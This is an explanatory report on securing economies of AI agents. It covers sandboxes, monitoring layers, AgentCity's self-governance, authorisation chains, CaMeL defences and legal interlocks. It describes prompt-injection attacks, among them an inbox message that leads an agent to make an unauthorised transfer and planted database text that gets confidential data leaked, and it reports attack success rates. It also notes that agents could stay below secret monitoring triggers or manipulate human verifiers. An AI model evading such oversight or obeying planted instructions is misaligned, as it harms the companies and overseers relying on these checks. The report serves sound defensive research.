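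Under monitoring and oversight, people and software decide whether agents already in the market may continue operating. The software looks for signs of collusion, concentrations of computing power, and clusters of agents that have begun to work as a unit. Certified human overseers investigate and can intervene. Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers to stay secret, since an agent that knows a transaction limit can stay just below it. But secrecy also prevents honest operators from designing their agents to avoid being wrongly blocked.

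Regulation controls the market from outside. Insurers can refuse to cover an agent that lacks adequate controls, which keeps it out if the market requires insurance. Governments can inspect or tax groups of agents that accumulate too much computing power. Courts can hold a group liable, much as company law holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. Courts usually act long after the harm, so they mainly affect how carefully owners set up their agents.

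The paper by Tomašev and colleagues is closer to a list of requirements than to a finished design. They acknowledge that many of these measures still need development, and they report no miss rate or compute overhead for any of them.

### The border of the sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues' most concrete proposal for market design is to have agents trade in a sandbox insulated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure.

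Agents get outside data by sending requests to vetted gateways, which return data from approved sources, rather than by browsing the web. A gateway for the accounts agent might return only a supplier's registered name and account number. An instruction hidden on a web page could then not reach the agent by that route. But the gateway is only as reliable as its sources. If a forger has changed the account number in the register, the agent receives the forged number from a source it has been told to trust.

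A person checks outgoing code, financial transactions and messages before they affect real systems. Complete isolation would offer more protection, but an accounts agent that could not make payments would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a permeable sandbox, in which the operators define, monitor and gate every channel. The market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel through which it does so could also let harm out, a conflict they call the "leakage problem".

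Human checks at the sandbox border are practical only while most of the agents' activity stays inside, because the number of outputs that leave determines how many reviewers are needed. Suppose the agents make 500,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them produce an output that leaves the sandbox. At two minutes each, checking these 5,000 outputs takes 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. If 20% of the decisions produce such an output, the job needs 417 people.

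### Oversight at machine speed

Three months before proposing these checks, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about human oversight in *Virtual Agent Economies*. The paper describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People may build one deliberately, or it may grow without a plan. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and probably permeable sandbox economy to develop by accident unless people intervene.

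They write that "real-time human oversight will often be impossible" because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Guardrails therefore have to be in place beforehand.

The two papers are largely compatible if people check what crosses the boundary and automatic rules govern the trading inside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* also offers a way to reduce the number of boundary checks. Agents could trade in their own currency, with some human oversight where it is exchanged for ordinary money. One person might then approve an exchange of €5,000 for a week's purchases instead of judging 2,000 separate trades. That person would limit how much the company could lose, but could not tell from the total whether one of the trades paid a forger.

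This solution fails when the outputs are both frequent and important. In one of the group's scenarios, personal assistants negotiate over the same holiday accommodation on behalf of their users. Every completed booking commits a person and a hotel, and there could be far more bookings than anyone could approve individually. *Distributional AGI Safety* says that human verification is probably necessary for consequential decisions, but acknowledges that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people doing it. In practice, this leads back to IMDA's advice to reserve human approval for the highest-stakes decisions, which is weaker than a human check on every output.

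In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices suddenly collapsed, which researchers attribute to interactions between automated trading programs. A similar event among AI agents in a permeable sandbox could spread to the real economy before anyone reacted. A company can't prevent this by insulating only its own agents, because permeability depends on everyone's choices. It would pay for the insulation and could still suffer in a crisis that began with a competitor's agents.

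### Agents that write their own rules

If people are too slow to direct the agents' dealings, the agents could make some of the rules themselves. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work, and proposes a separation of powers modelled on constitutional government. AgentCity, which Ruan and a co-author presented in April 2026, applies this separation to agents with different owners. Agents write operating rules, fixed software executes them, and people adjudicate.

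Suppose agents from several companies want to build a shared system for processing invoices. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal to divide the job into tasks. The agents debate and rank the proposals, and the vote counts only if 60% take part. Software then rejects any plan that exceeds the budget or breaks constitutional rules written by people. Another agent enters the approved budgets and deadlines into a template, and a program checks that they match what the agents voted for.

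The result is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger designed so that no single participant can alter past entries. Agents bid for the tasks, and an agent that finishes one must commit to a log of its work before the contract moves to the next stage. The software then compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, verifies the result and applies a final set of output rules. Disputes and suspicious cases go to a panel of people, who can freeze agents, change the constitutional rules and penalise an agent's human owner.

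The agents have only narrow power to legislate. They decide who does what, by when and for how much, but cannot change the voting procedure or the basic rules. This is closer to project planning than to lawmaking, and it leaves people with more authority than the language of self-government implies.

AgentCity estimates that its behaviour check would wrongly block 2.28% of harmless tasks, assuming that normal variation follows a bell curve. In a project with 250 tasks, it would freeze five or six harmless ones until a person released them. The paper also estimates that human reviewers would find only 30% to 50% of flaws deliberately hidden in a contract's logic. Neither figure was measured.

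The designers planned a test and published their predictions beforehand. The main experiment has 200 agents, some of them selfish or hostile, and compares the full system with three simpler versions. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000. The designers predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of its project milestones, compared with less than 40% without any rules. When they published the design, the experiments were still running, and the only results came from a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. Even a success would be weak evidence about human adjudication, because a program with fixed decision rules plays the part of the panel.

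Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and his paper ties the separation of powers to the NetX blockchain and its token. NetX's *The Road Ahead* says that NetX "is building the government" for the economy of agents. This interest is a reason to ask whether the design needs a blockchain, though it doesn't make the design wrong. Companies that trust a common operator could separate the same powers with an ordinary database, so a public ledger is more useful when they have no such operator.

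### How many links a person can inspect

AgentCity's designers offer a simple measure of how much of a network a person can see. They treat each piece of software as a point and draw a link wherever one piece calls another or sends it data. The inspectability of the network for a person h is

I(h) = links that h can see / all links.

A project with 50 software services, each of which depends on three others, has 150 links. If one company owns all the services, its auditor can see every link, and I(h) is 1. If a partner owns 25 of them, the designers put I(h) at about 0.5. That is correct if the auditor sees only the links that start from the company's own services, which are 75 of the 150. If the auditor sees only links between two of the company's services, and the links are spread at random, I(h) falls to about 0.25.

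Even a fully visible network takes time to inspect. The designers allow five minutes per link, so inspecting the project takes 12.5 hours. For m projects, each with n services and k links per service, there are m × n × k links to inspect.

| Projects | Services per project | Links per service | Total links | Hours to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 600 | 50 |
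| 8 | 100 | 6 | 4,800 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 83,333 |

Each of the three quantities doubles between the second row and the third, so the work grows eightfold. The work in the last row would take one full-time auditor about 40 years. The designers suggest that agents might finish the four projects in the second row in less than two hours. In that time, one auditor could inspect 24 of the 600 links, or 4%.

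Recording every link on a public ledger would raise I(h) to 1, even for links inside a partner company. It would not shorten the inspection or show what happens inside each service. The count would also miss unrecorded links. If the 50 services had another 50 links outside the ledger, the true value would be 150/200, or 0.75, but a count based on the ledger alone would still give 1. Inspectability is best read as an upper limit on human oversight. The ledger may be more useful to automatic checks, which can read all the links, and to investigators who already know which payment went wrong.

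### Messages, fees and delay

Debate between agents uses a lot of computing. If 20 agents each write one message in each of three rounds, and each reads everything the others write, they write 60 messages and read them 1,140 times in total. With 200 agents, the totals rise to 600 messages and 119,400 readings. At 150 words per message, the 200 agents read about 18 million words to make a single decision, and AgentCity repeats the procedure whenever it divides a task further. For high-value tasks, several agents also do the same work and compare results. Using three agents instead of one adds 200% to the compute, not including any later checking of the answer.

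Estimated ledger fees are low, but they depend heavily on assumed prices. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, charges for computation and storage in units called gas, whose price varies. *AGNT2* (2026), also from AgentCity's two designers, measures the gas needed to hold and pay out a project's money. At the paper's assumed prices, the fee is $1.02 for one agent and $5.87 for 20. AgentCity's own figures are projections, and at least one may be too low. Its designers expect registering an agent to use 85,000 to 100,000 gas, while *DART* (2026), a system with different contracts, used 166,078 on a test machine.

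The cost of securing a tamper-resistant log on Ethereum depends heavily on the gas price, which is measured in gwei, a small unit of Ethereum's currency. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) estimates that securing a log of 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself at a gas price of 30 gwei, and $2.30 on a cheaper ledger built on top of Ethereum. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between agents, uses gas prices of 0.1 to 0.5 gwei, at which the same log would cost between $23 and $115 on Ethereum itself.

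Larger batches reduce the fee but give someone more time to alter the records before they are secured. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a 100-second window. A batch of 1,000 costs a tenth as much and leaves a window of about 17 minutes.

Payments that pass through intermediaries also cost more. *AgentValve* uses about 2.7 million gas to authorise a payment over eight separate routes, compared with about 54,000 for a plain transfer. At the paper's prices, the authorisation costs between $0.67 and $3.36, which hardly matters for an €18,400 invoice but would rule out buying ten cents' worth of data.

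Delay depends on how long the agents wait for the ledger to confirm their actions. AgentCity puts the gap between an action and its confirmation at 0.25 to 6.2 seconds. If 250 tasks had to wait for confirmation one after another, the project would take between one and 26 minutes longer. If the agents don't wait, only the software outside the ledger protects against a harmful action during the gap. A case that goes to the human panel will take much longer.

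Safety checks that make an agent slower and more expensive can drive it out of the market, because a customer who cannot judge its safety will probably choose a competitor without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage floods of requests. Rewards for good behaviour also need funding. AgentCity pays a bonus to agents with good reputations, but in its designers' worked example the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out about $98,700. The designers propose smaller bonuses, a cap or higher fees to close the gap.

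### Whether the layers fail together

Tomašev and colleagues say that their four layers would be robust enough if component failures were largely uncorrelated. Two checks that each miss one dangerous case in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their errors are independent. The paper does not test this condition, and parts of the design make it doubtful.

The layers all rely on the same logs. The market produces them, the monitoring software analyses them, and investigators and courts later use them as evidence. If a harmful payment is never logged, every layer may miss it. Deposits, reputations and liability also depend on a single register that links agents to their owners. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that anyone who took control of this central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Similarly, AgentCity's designers accept that it has no defence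 left if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

The agents may also share a model. *Distributional AGI Safety* counts this as an advantage because copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. But it weakens oversight, because an AI judge that runs on the same model as the accounts agent will tend to repeat that agent's mistakes. AgentCity's designers warn that having several agents repeat a task adds little protection if they all use one model, and they propose using models from several providers.

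Some evidence suggests that mixing models changes how agents judge one another. Fortune (2026) describes a simulation in which societies of AI agents voted on proposals. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude approved 98% of them. Agreement was about 55% to 85% in the societies that used Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, and disagreement was greatest in the society that mixed models. Mixed groups therefore seem less likely to approve everything automatically. But the approval rates don't show which society was better at rejecting bad proposals, because they don't show how many proposals were bad.

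Checks that use different information are less likely to fail on the same case. If someone has forged an invoice and altered the supplier file to match, the language model and the rule that compares account numbers may both miss the fraud, but a clerk who calls the supplier at the number on an old paper contract could still catch it. An operator could measure how independent its checks are by running the same known dangerous cases through all of them and recording which cases each one misses. Tomašev and colleagues don't report such a test, and neither does the AgentCity paper.

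## Tracing an agent's action to a person who authorised it

AgentCity's ledger can show which agent paid an invoice and when, but not whether someone with authority to spend the company's money ordered the payment. To find that out, an auditor has to trace the payment back through every agent that handled the job to a person with that authority. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Such industry surveys may be biased, but the figure suggests the problem is common.

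In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources and argue that a system should authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, because nobody knows at the start of a task which calls the agent will make.

### Five levels of principal

The review uses "principal" broadly, for anyone or anything whose authority or accountability matters to a tool call. It distinguishes five levels, which the invoice example fits as follows:

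- The user is the finance manager, who asks for the payment.
- The operator is the company, which sets up the agent, gives it credentials and decides its policies.
- The orchestrating agent is the accounts agent, which divides up the job.
- The sub-agents do the parts. One reads the invoice and another prepares the payment.
- The tool endpoint is the bank's payment service, which moves the money.

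The payment has to fall within what both the user and the operator permit. The manager may ask for something company policy forbids, or the company may have installed a tool this manager has no right to use. The agents can pass on only the authority they have received.

A tool endpoint can also supply content. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but strangers can put text in it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat who gave authority to whom and where each piece of content came from as separate questions, and a gate needs the answers to both.

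### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation determines whether the requester may do this particular thing. When the accounts agent contacts the bank, its credential proves that it is the company's agent, but not that the company wants to pay €18,400 into this account.

Many agents get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. An OAuth token lists permissions such as "send email" or "read files", but these ordinary permissions don't specify the recipient, the purpose or the person who asked. A newer extension lets a token include the details of one transaction, but companies still have no shared vocabulary for stating a task's purpose.

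The review describes a tool call by seven items, which in plain words are:

call = (chain, operation, target, arguments, scope, time, origin)

The chain lists everyone who passed on authority, and the scope is what they permitted. The arguments include the amount, and the origin is the content that prompted the call. Authentication usually confirms only the agent making the call, which is the last link in the chain.

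### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Suppose the finance manager tells the accounts agent on Monday to pay the invoice by Friday. The authority could pass down the delegation chain like this:

| Holder | Permitted actions | Amount | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Order payments to suppliers on file | €20,000 per payment | None |
| Accounts agent | Read this invoice and pay this supplier | One payment of up to €18,400 | Friday, 17:00 |
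| Reading sub-agent | Read this invoice | None | One reading |
| Payment sub-agent | Pay this supplier's account on file | One payment of €18,400 | Ten minutes after the hand-over |

If Sᵢ is the set of actions that one holder may take, and Sᵢ₊₁ the set that the next may take, a hand-over is valid only if

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ.

The receiver may take only actions that the giver was already allowed to take. The reading sub-agent has no permission to pay, so it can't give that permission to anyone.

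Some access tokens enforce this rule. The holder of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, can add a restriction such as "only until 17:00" before passing the token on. The service that receives the token must be able to check the restriction, though. A bank can check an amount or a time, but it would struggle to check "only for goods that have arrived".

The first hand-over is the hardest, because the manager wrote a sentence and the gate requires exact limits. A model can translate the sentence into limits, but Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular if the agent's own model does it. Text that manipulates the agent could then widen the limits. The manager could confirm the limits before they take effect, or the company could use approved templates for common tasks, which are easier to verify but less flexible.

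The gate needs to check that the task is still open, as well as the permission's expiry time. Otherwise, if the manager cancels the job on Wednesday, the accounts agent's permission remains valid until Friday.

### A check outside the model

The review calls the gate that applies these limits a policy enforcement point. It must sit outside the model, because an instruction such as "never pay unknown accounts" only makes a violation less likely. For the invoice with the changed account number, the gate would check five things:

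1. The operation is a payment, which the payment sub-agent may make.
2. The target is an account that isn't on file, so this check fails.
3. The amount is €18,400, which is within the limit.
4. The ten minutes have not yet passed.
5. The account number came from the invoice, which the company didn't write, so this check fails too.

The gate blocks the payment without detecting that the invoice is forged. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent has to summarise a week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request for salary data. The gate blocks the agent's call to the personnel system because the task covers only the calendar.

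In that example, the agent next tries to email someone outside the company. A gate at the email service can check the token, which is valid, and the outside address, but it has no record of the invitation that prompted the message. It must therefore either block all such email or let this one through. A gate in the agent's own software has the history, but calls can bypass it. The review therefore recommends using both.

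Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, divides the work of the gate further. One component decides whether to allow an action, a second issues a permit for that action alone, and a third verifies the permit and logs the action before passing it on. The third component checks the signatures, the policy version, whether the permit matches the action, whether the permit has expired or already been used, and whether the agent is in quarantine; it interprets nothing. If the deciding component fails, agents can continue low-risk work under permits issued in advance, but irreversible actions stop. Goujon, an architect at IBM France, presents this as a conceptual design and reports no measurements.

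### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it, because it can't tell whose authority applies to a request. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Language-model agents are especially prone to it, because they read instructions from their principals and text from strangers in the same way.

Suppose the manager asks the accounts agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires no payments. One message requests an urgent transfer, and the agent includes this request in the work it hands to the payment sub-agent, without mentioning that the original job was only to read. The sub-agent calls the bank with a valid credential, and the bank makes the transfer.

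The sender could not have logged in to the company's bank account, but the agent had authority to use it, and the bank correctly identified the agent. A stronger login would not have helped, because it would only have made the bank more certain that the request came from the company.

Narrow delegation would have prevented this payment, because an agent with permission only to read has no payment authority for anyone else to use. Surapani and colleagues also propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it sends, changes or pays anything. This is sensible for payments, but most office tasks begin with reading an email or a document, so sending every case to a person would soon cause approval fatigue. Automatic rules would have to decide most cases.

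### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues turn these failures into seven requirements.

| Requirement | In the invoice case | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The payment leads back to the finance manager | Each organisation verifies only its own part of the chain |
| Explicit delegation | A record names the supplier, amount and deadline | Systems share no vocabulary for the purpose of a task |
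| Narrowing | The payment sub-agent gets no more authority than the accounts agent has | A receiver in another organisation can't verify that the authority narrowed |
| Aggregate limits | Everything the agents learn or do stays within the task as a whole | No mechanism in the review enforces such a limit |
| Validity over time | Cancelling the job also stops pending payments | Permissions expire by the clock, whatever the state of the task |
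| Enforcement at the call | A gate outside the model can refuse the payment | No standard ensures that every call passes through such a gate |
| Tamper-resistant audit | An auditor can reconstruct who ordered the payment and why | Nobody can reliably join the logs of different organisations |

No deployment in the reviewed literature meets all seven requirements across several organisations. The review rates Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents, as substantially covering attribution, validity over time, enforcement and audit. It finds no coverage of narrowing, because a sub-agent runs with a role's permissions, regardless of what the user delegated. The attribution rating is generous, because a call can be traced to the agent's role but the record omits the human sponsor.

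Two team members assigned the ratings from documents, without testing the systems. A rating of "none" means they found no suitable mechanism in their sources, many of which are preprints. Even with a complete audit trail, a signature can prove that the manager's key authorised the job, but not that the manager intended this particular payment.

### When permitted actions add up

Aggregate limits are the only requirement for which the review finds at best partial coverage. Surapani and colleagues are mainly concerned with information. An agent may read several sources, each with permission, and work out something it had no permission to know.

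Suppose an agent that prepares staffing reports is allowed to read a department's total pay but not anyone's salary. In May, eight people earn €38,400 in total. One person leaves, and in June the other seven earn €33,200. If nobody else's pay changed, the person who left earned €5,200 a month. The agent was allowed to read both totals, so a gate that checks each call separately would allow both calls.

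Database researchers have studied such inferences since the 1970s, but agents combine many kinds of sources and reason about them in ordinary language. Existing tools can limit the number of queries or label where information came from. None of the mechanisms in the review compares what an agent has gathered with what its original task required.

Money is easier to limit because a program can add it up, but the rule that authority may only narrow isn't enough. Suppose the manager gives the accounts agent a budget of €100,000, and the agent gives each of five sub-agents permission to spend up to €100,000. No sub-agent has more authority than the accounts agent, yet together they could spend €500,000. If B is the original budget and b₁ to bₖ are the sub-agents' budgets, the company also needs

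b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

The gates must also count spending correctly. If €30,000 remains and two gates each approve a payment of €18,400 at the same instant, the agents spend €36,800. Goujon requires either a shared count that the gates update one request at a time or a separate share of the budget for each gate. The shared count can cause delays. With separate shares of €15,000, neither gate could approve an €18,400 payment, even though the remaining budget would cover it.

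### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates instructions from content inside the agent. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

1. The planning model sees the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the details, finds the purchase order and makes the payment.
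2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs someone to make sense of the invoice, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's policies.

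A sentence in the invoice asking for a second payment has no effect, because the program contains only one payment. The changed account number is harder to stop because it is data, not an instruction. If the program takes the account number from the invoice, it will run as planned and pay the forger, so the company also needs a policy that payment details must come from the supplier file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which CaMeL's policy check blocks an altered recipient address.

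Documents can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program pays overdue invoices at once and others on Friday, a forger can get paid sooner by changing an invoice's due date.

CaMeL blocks some useful work because the planner must write the program before seeing any data. It can't carry out a request such as "do whatever the supplier's letter asks" unless the planner has anticipated the letter's contents. The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL agents could do reasonably well.

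They then tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four others. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, however, describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, as comparable to an unprotected agent's. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the type of work.

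The compute overhead also varies with the task. The planner has to process longer tool descriptions, and the program calls the second model once for each piece of text that needs interpreting. Looking up one account number requires no such call, while summarising 40 invoices one at a time requires 40. The interpreter's own checks don't use a language model.

### CaMeL between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this protection can fail when agents delegate work. In their demonstration, an orchestrating agent retrieved information from a database and included a summary of it in an instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, including text that an outsider had put in the database. The messaging agent then sent confidential data to the outsider, even though all three agents were running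 CaMeL.

Multi-CaMeL gives each hand-over two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool. The receiving planner gets the name of an item to send, such as "summary", but not its contents.

The team tried 949 cases with planted instructions on each model. On average, the attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from zero on GPT-5.5 to 36.1% on GPT-4.1. Zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, and attackers who adapt to the defence may do better. The team ran the tests without any policies on data, so the results don't cover a forged account number.

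On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. For a company that already uses CaMeL, this is a small loss in exchange for closing a known gap.

*CaMeLoT*, another successor, adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might require every payment to come after a matching purchase order. Static verification checks a program against its rules before the program runs. A liveness rule requires something to happen eventually, such as the agent reporting every payment to the manager.

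### Fixed rules and model-based judges

Fixed rules usually need far less computation than a language model that judges each action. Surapani and colleagues say an ordinary database permission check takes microseconds, while a policy decision that considers the task, the delegation chain and the origin of the data may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Goujon allows up to half a second for the whole authorisation process.

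A model-based judge that reads 4,000 tokens of context for each of 200 calls processes 800,000 tokens per task, which costs €14.40 at Goujon's assumed price of €18 per million. This cost is acceptable for a large contract but not for sorting email.

Fixed rules need more human work because people have to write, test and update them. In Goujon's cost model for a system of 500 components, governance staff account for 60% of the yearly running cost and the agents' computing for 7%. These figures are assumptions, but they show why comparing only computing costs would favour fixed rules too much.

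Fixed rules are more predictable than a model because they return the same verdict for the same input, so engineers can test them before use. A model may refuse a planted instruction many times and then follow it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But a rule with a gap fails every time someone uses that gap, and even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if its input is false.

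Model-based judges cover more cases than rules do. A rule can confirm that an account is on file, but it can't easily check whether a consultant's invoice matches the work the consultant did. A model can compare the invoice with the contract and the emails, but this requires reading text from outsiders, who could use it to influence the model's verdict.

The review recommends fixed rules for anything that must never happen and model-based checks to reduce or sort the remaining cases. Claude Code's action classifier has a role similar to that of these checks. This division seems right for payments. Surapani and colleagues also note that studies often omit the false-block rate. Without it, a gate that refuses everything would look perfect.

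### Two signatures for wider authority

Someone who can change the rules can authorise a payment without interacting with the agent. Goujon therefore requires two human signatures for any policy change that widens what agents may do. If the company wants to raise its payment limit from €20,000 to €50,000, a policy engineer drafts the change, and both the person responsible for the agents' objectives and an independent auditor must sign it. Nobody can be both engineer and auditor for the same set of policies, and no agent can edit the rules.

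Either signatory can tighten a rule alone, with immediate effect. If fraud is under way, the auditor can lower the limit to zero without waiting for a colleague. Goujon argues that a refusal creates no new security risk, but a mistaken restriction could stop the company from paying any of its suppliers.

To undo a faulty change, the company publishes the old rules under a new version number. The gates then reject permits issued under the faulty version. If the company reused the old version number, the gates might accept older permits that the company had already cancelled.

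Two signatures protect against one stolen key or one dishonest employee, but not against two people who approve each other's changes without reading them. The gate can't detect a harmful policy that carries both signatures. An attacker who takes over the component that decides on individual actions can bypass the policy without changing it.

The signatures also help when no one ordered a particular payment. For example, a company might permit its agents to pay all routine invoices under €500. Goujon attributes each action under such a standing permission to the two people who signed the policy. This gives an auditor names to start from, although legal responsibility may lie elsewhere.

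## Testing whether the authority behind a request is legitimate

A legitimacy check tests whether the authority behind a request is lawful, accountable and properly obtained. Two signatures on a policy let an auditor identify the people who signed it, but don't show that those people had the right to sign. A legitimacy check is harder to automate than a permissions check because most of the facts it needs are outside the computer system.

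### Permission, legal authority and legitimacy

Suppose the company with the accounts agent has five directors. Two of them hold a board meeting on a Sunday without telling the other three, and appoint one of themselves managing director. On Monday he shows the minutes to the IT department, which gives him the managing director's account. He then tells the agent to pay €18,400 to a consultancy on the supplier file and to leave the payment out of the monthly report.

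Suppose a man appointed at a board meeting that most directors knew nothing about orders an AI system to make a hidden payment to a supplier. The system's permissions allow the payment because his credential is genuine, the supplier is on file and the amount is below the limit. But he probably has no legal authority to order it, because a board can't normally make a valid appointment at such a meeting. He also got the post by shutting out people who were entitled to a say, and hiding the payment stops them from holding him to account.

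The three tests can give different answers, although in a well-run company they usually agree and are therefore easy to treat as one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary case of disagreement, in which an agent places an order above its spending limit with a supplier that its software is permitted to contact. Other combinations of answers are possible.

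| Case | System permissions | Legal authority | Fairly obtained and accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director from the secret meeting orders a payment | Yes | No | No |
| A manager with authority to spend €20,000 orders goods for €30,000 from an approved supplier | Yes | No | Yes |
| A government freezes its critics' bank accounts under an emergency law that it passed overnight and that bars any appeal | Yes | Yes, if the law is valid | No |
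| A newly elected mayor orders a payment before anyone has set up her account | No | Yes | Yes |

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues argue that current software standards can show that an agent exists and may connect to a service, but not whom it legally acts for, whether that person had authority for this act, or who pays if it goes wrong. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, and a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley attributed this to the lack of agreed standards on these points. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the user.

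Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), places a gate called a legal interlock between an agent and any act with legal consequences. For the supplier's invoice, it would work like this:

1. **Registration.** The company enters the agent in an independent register, much as a founder registers a company. The entry ties the agent to a legal person, here the company, and to a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's identity and state. Anyone can look up the agent, but only the registrar can see who stands behind it.
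2. **Legal instruments.** The company signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, partly in ordinary legal language and partly in code. The company and the supplier can also sign a contract that governs dealings between their agents.
3. **Evaluation.** When the agent proposes the payment, the interlock confirms that this is the registered agent and tests the payment against the mandate and the contract.
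4. **Verdict.** The interlock allows the payment, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to the control plane, a server that holds the agent's full legal record and current status.
5. **Record.** The interlock logs the agent, the version of each instrument, the verdict, the time and a fingerprint of the message. The payment details stay with the companies unless an instrument requires otherwise.
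6. **Revocation.** If the company withdraws the agent's authority, the control plane tells the interlock at once and cancels every credential that the agent passed to its sub-agents.

This would stop the €30,000 order. Whether it would stop the payment ordered by the director from the secret meeting depends on how the mandate is worded. The payment would go through if the mandate allows orders from "the managing director" and the IT department decides who that is, but not if a change of managing director needs the signatures of three directors.

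AULA provides for such joint approvals, and Blycha and colleagues give an ancient precedent. In the Chinese state of Qin, a commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured soldiers only if his half of a bronze tally matched the ruler's, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. They also cite the historian Sima Qian's account of Jin Bi, a general who doubted an order because it did not fit the circumstances, even though the tally matched. A matching tally proved only that the bearer had the other half. Software that checks credentials has the same limitation unless somebody also gives it information about the circumstances and a way to judge them.

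#### Legal language and code

Blycha and colleagues argue that a drafter can keep legal wording such as "reasonable" or "in good faith" without translating it into code, by pairing it with a separate rule that a computer can apply. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent". The paired rule requires it to call for instructions five times a day on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

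An agent passes the coded rule if it makes its calls and follows the instructions. A person or a court can decide later whether it was a good agent, and in such a dispute the legal wording prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The parties can also name a semantic evaluator, either a person or an AI model, to judge the act against the wording before it happens. Pairing the coded rule with the legal wording avoids a bad translation of the law into code, but it also means that an "allow" verdict does not prove an act was lawful.

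A further clause can bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply to the action, in the version in force when it is taken. This depends on how governments publish their laws. Australia has a free interface that lets software retrieve federal legislation as it stood on a given date. Singapore publishes past versions online but has no such interface. The rules that governments have translated into code are mostly exact ones, such as those for benefits and taxes. A law that calls for judgement would still go to the semantic evaluator or a person.

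#### Ending an agent's authority

Under common law, a company that has presented someone as its agent can remain bound by that agent's dealings with people who don't know that the authority has been revoked. This complicates revocation for AI agents, which may deal with thousands of such people.

With AULA, another company's interlock blocks the agent once it has received the revocation. If the revocation hasn't arrived, the agent can keep acting until its credential expires. If the credential is valid for ten minutes and the agent makes a payment every two seconds, up to 300 payments could go through after the agent's company has withdrawn its authority. A one-minute credential would reduce this to 30, but the agent would have to renew it ten times as often.

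### Judgment written in advance

No clerk can examine a payment every two seconds, so under AULA the responsible person decides beforehand, in the clauses of the mandate, how the gate should treat each kind of act. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades happen later without the investor's attention, but they can fairly be attributed to the investor. Employers have long controlled large workforces in a similar way, by delegating authority within fixed limits.

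The mandate could save reviewers a lot of time. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 payments a week would take 833 hours. If the mandate is enough to decide 98% of them, reviewing the remaining 200 would take about 17 hours. The quality of the other 9,800 decisions would depend on whether the mandate's drafter foresaw those cases.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and take an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs a profitable online shop by dubious methods. A spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not prevent misleading prices. A semantic evaluator might catch them, and so might a monitor that compares the agent's conduct with the pattern its mandate describes. Anything these checks miss goes to a person or a court afterwards.

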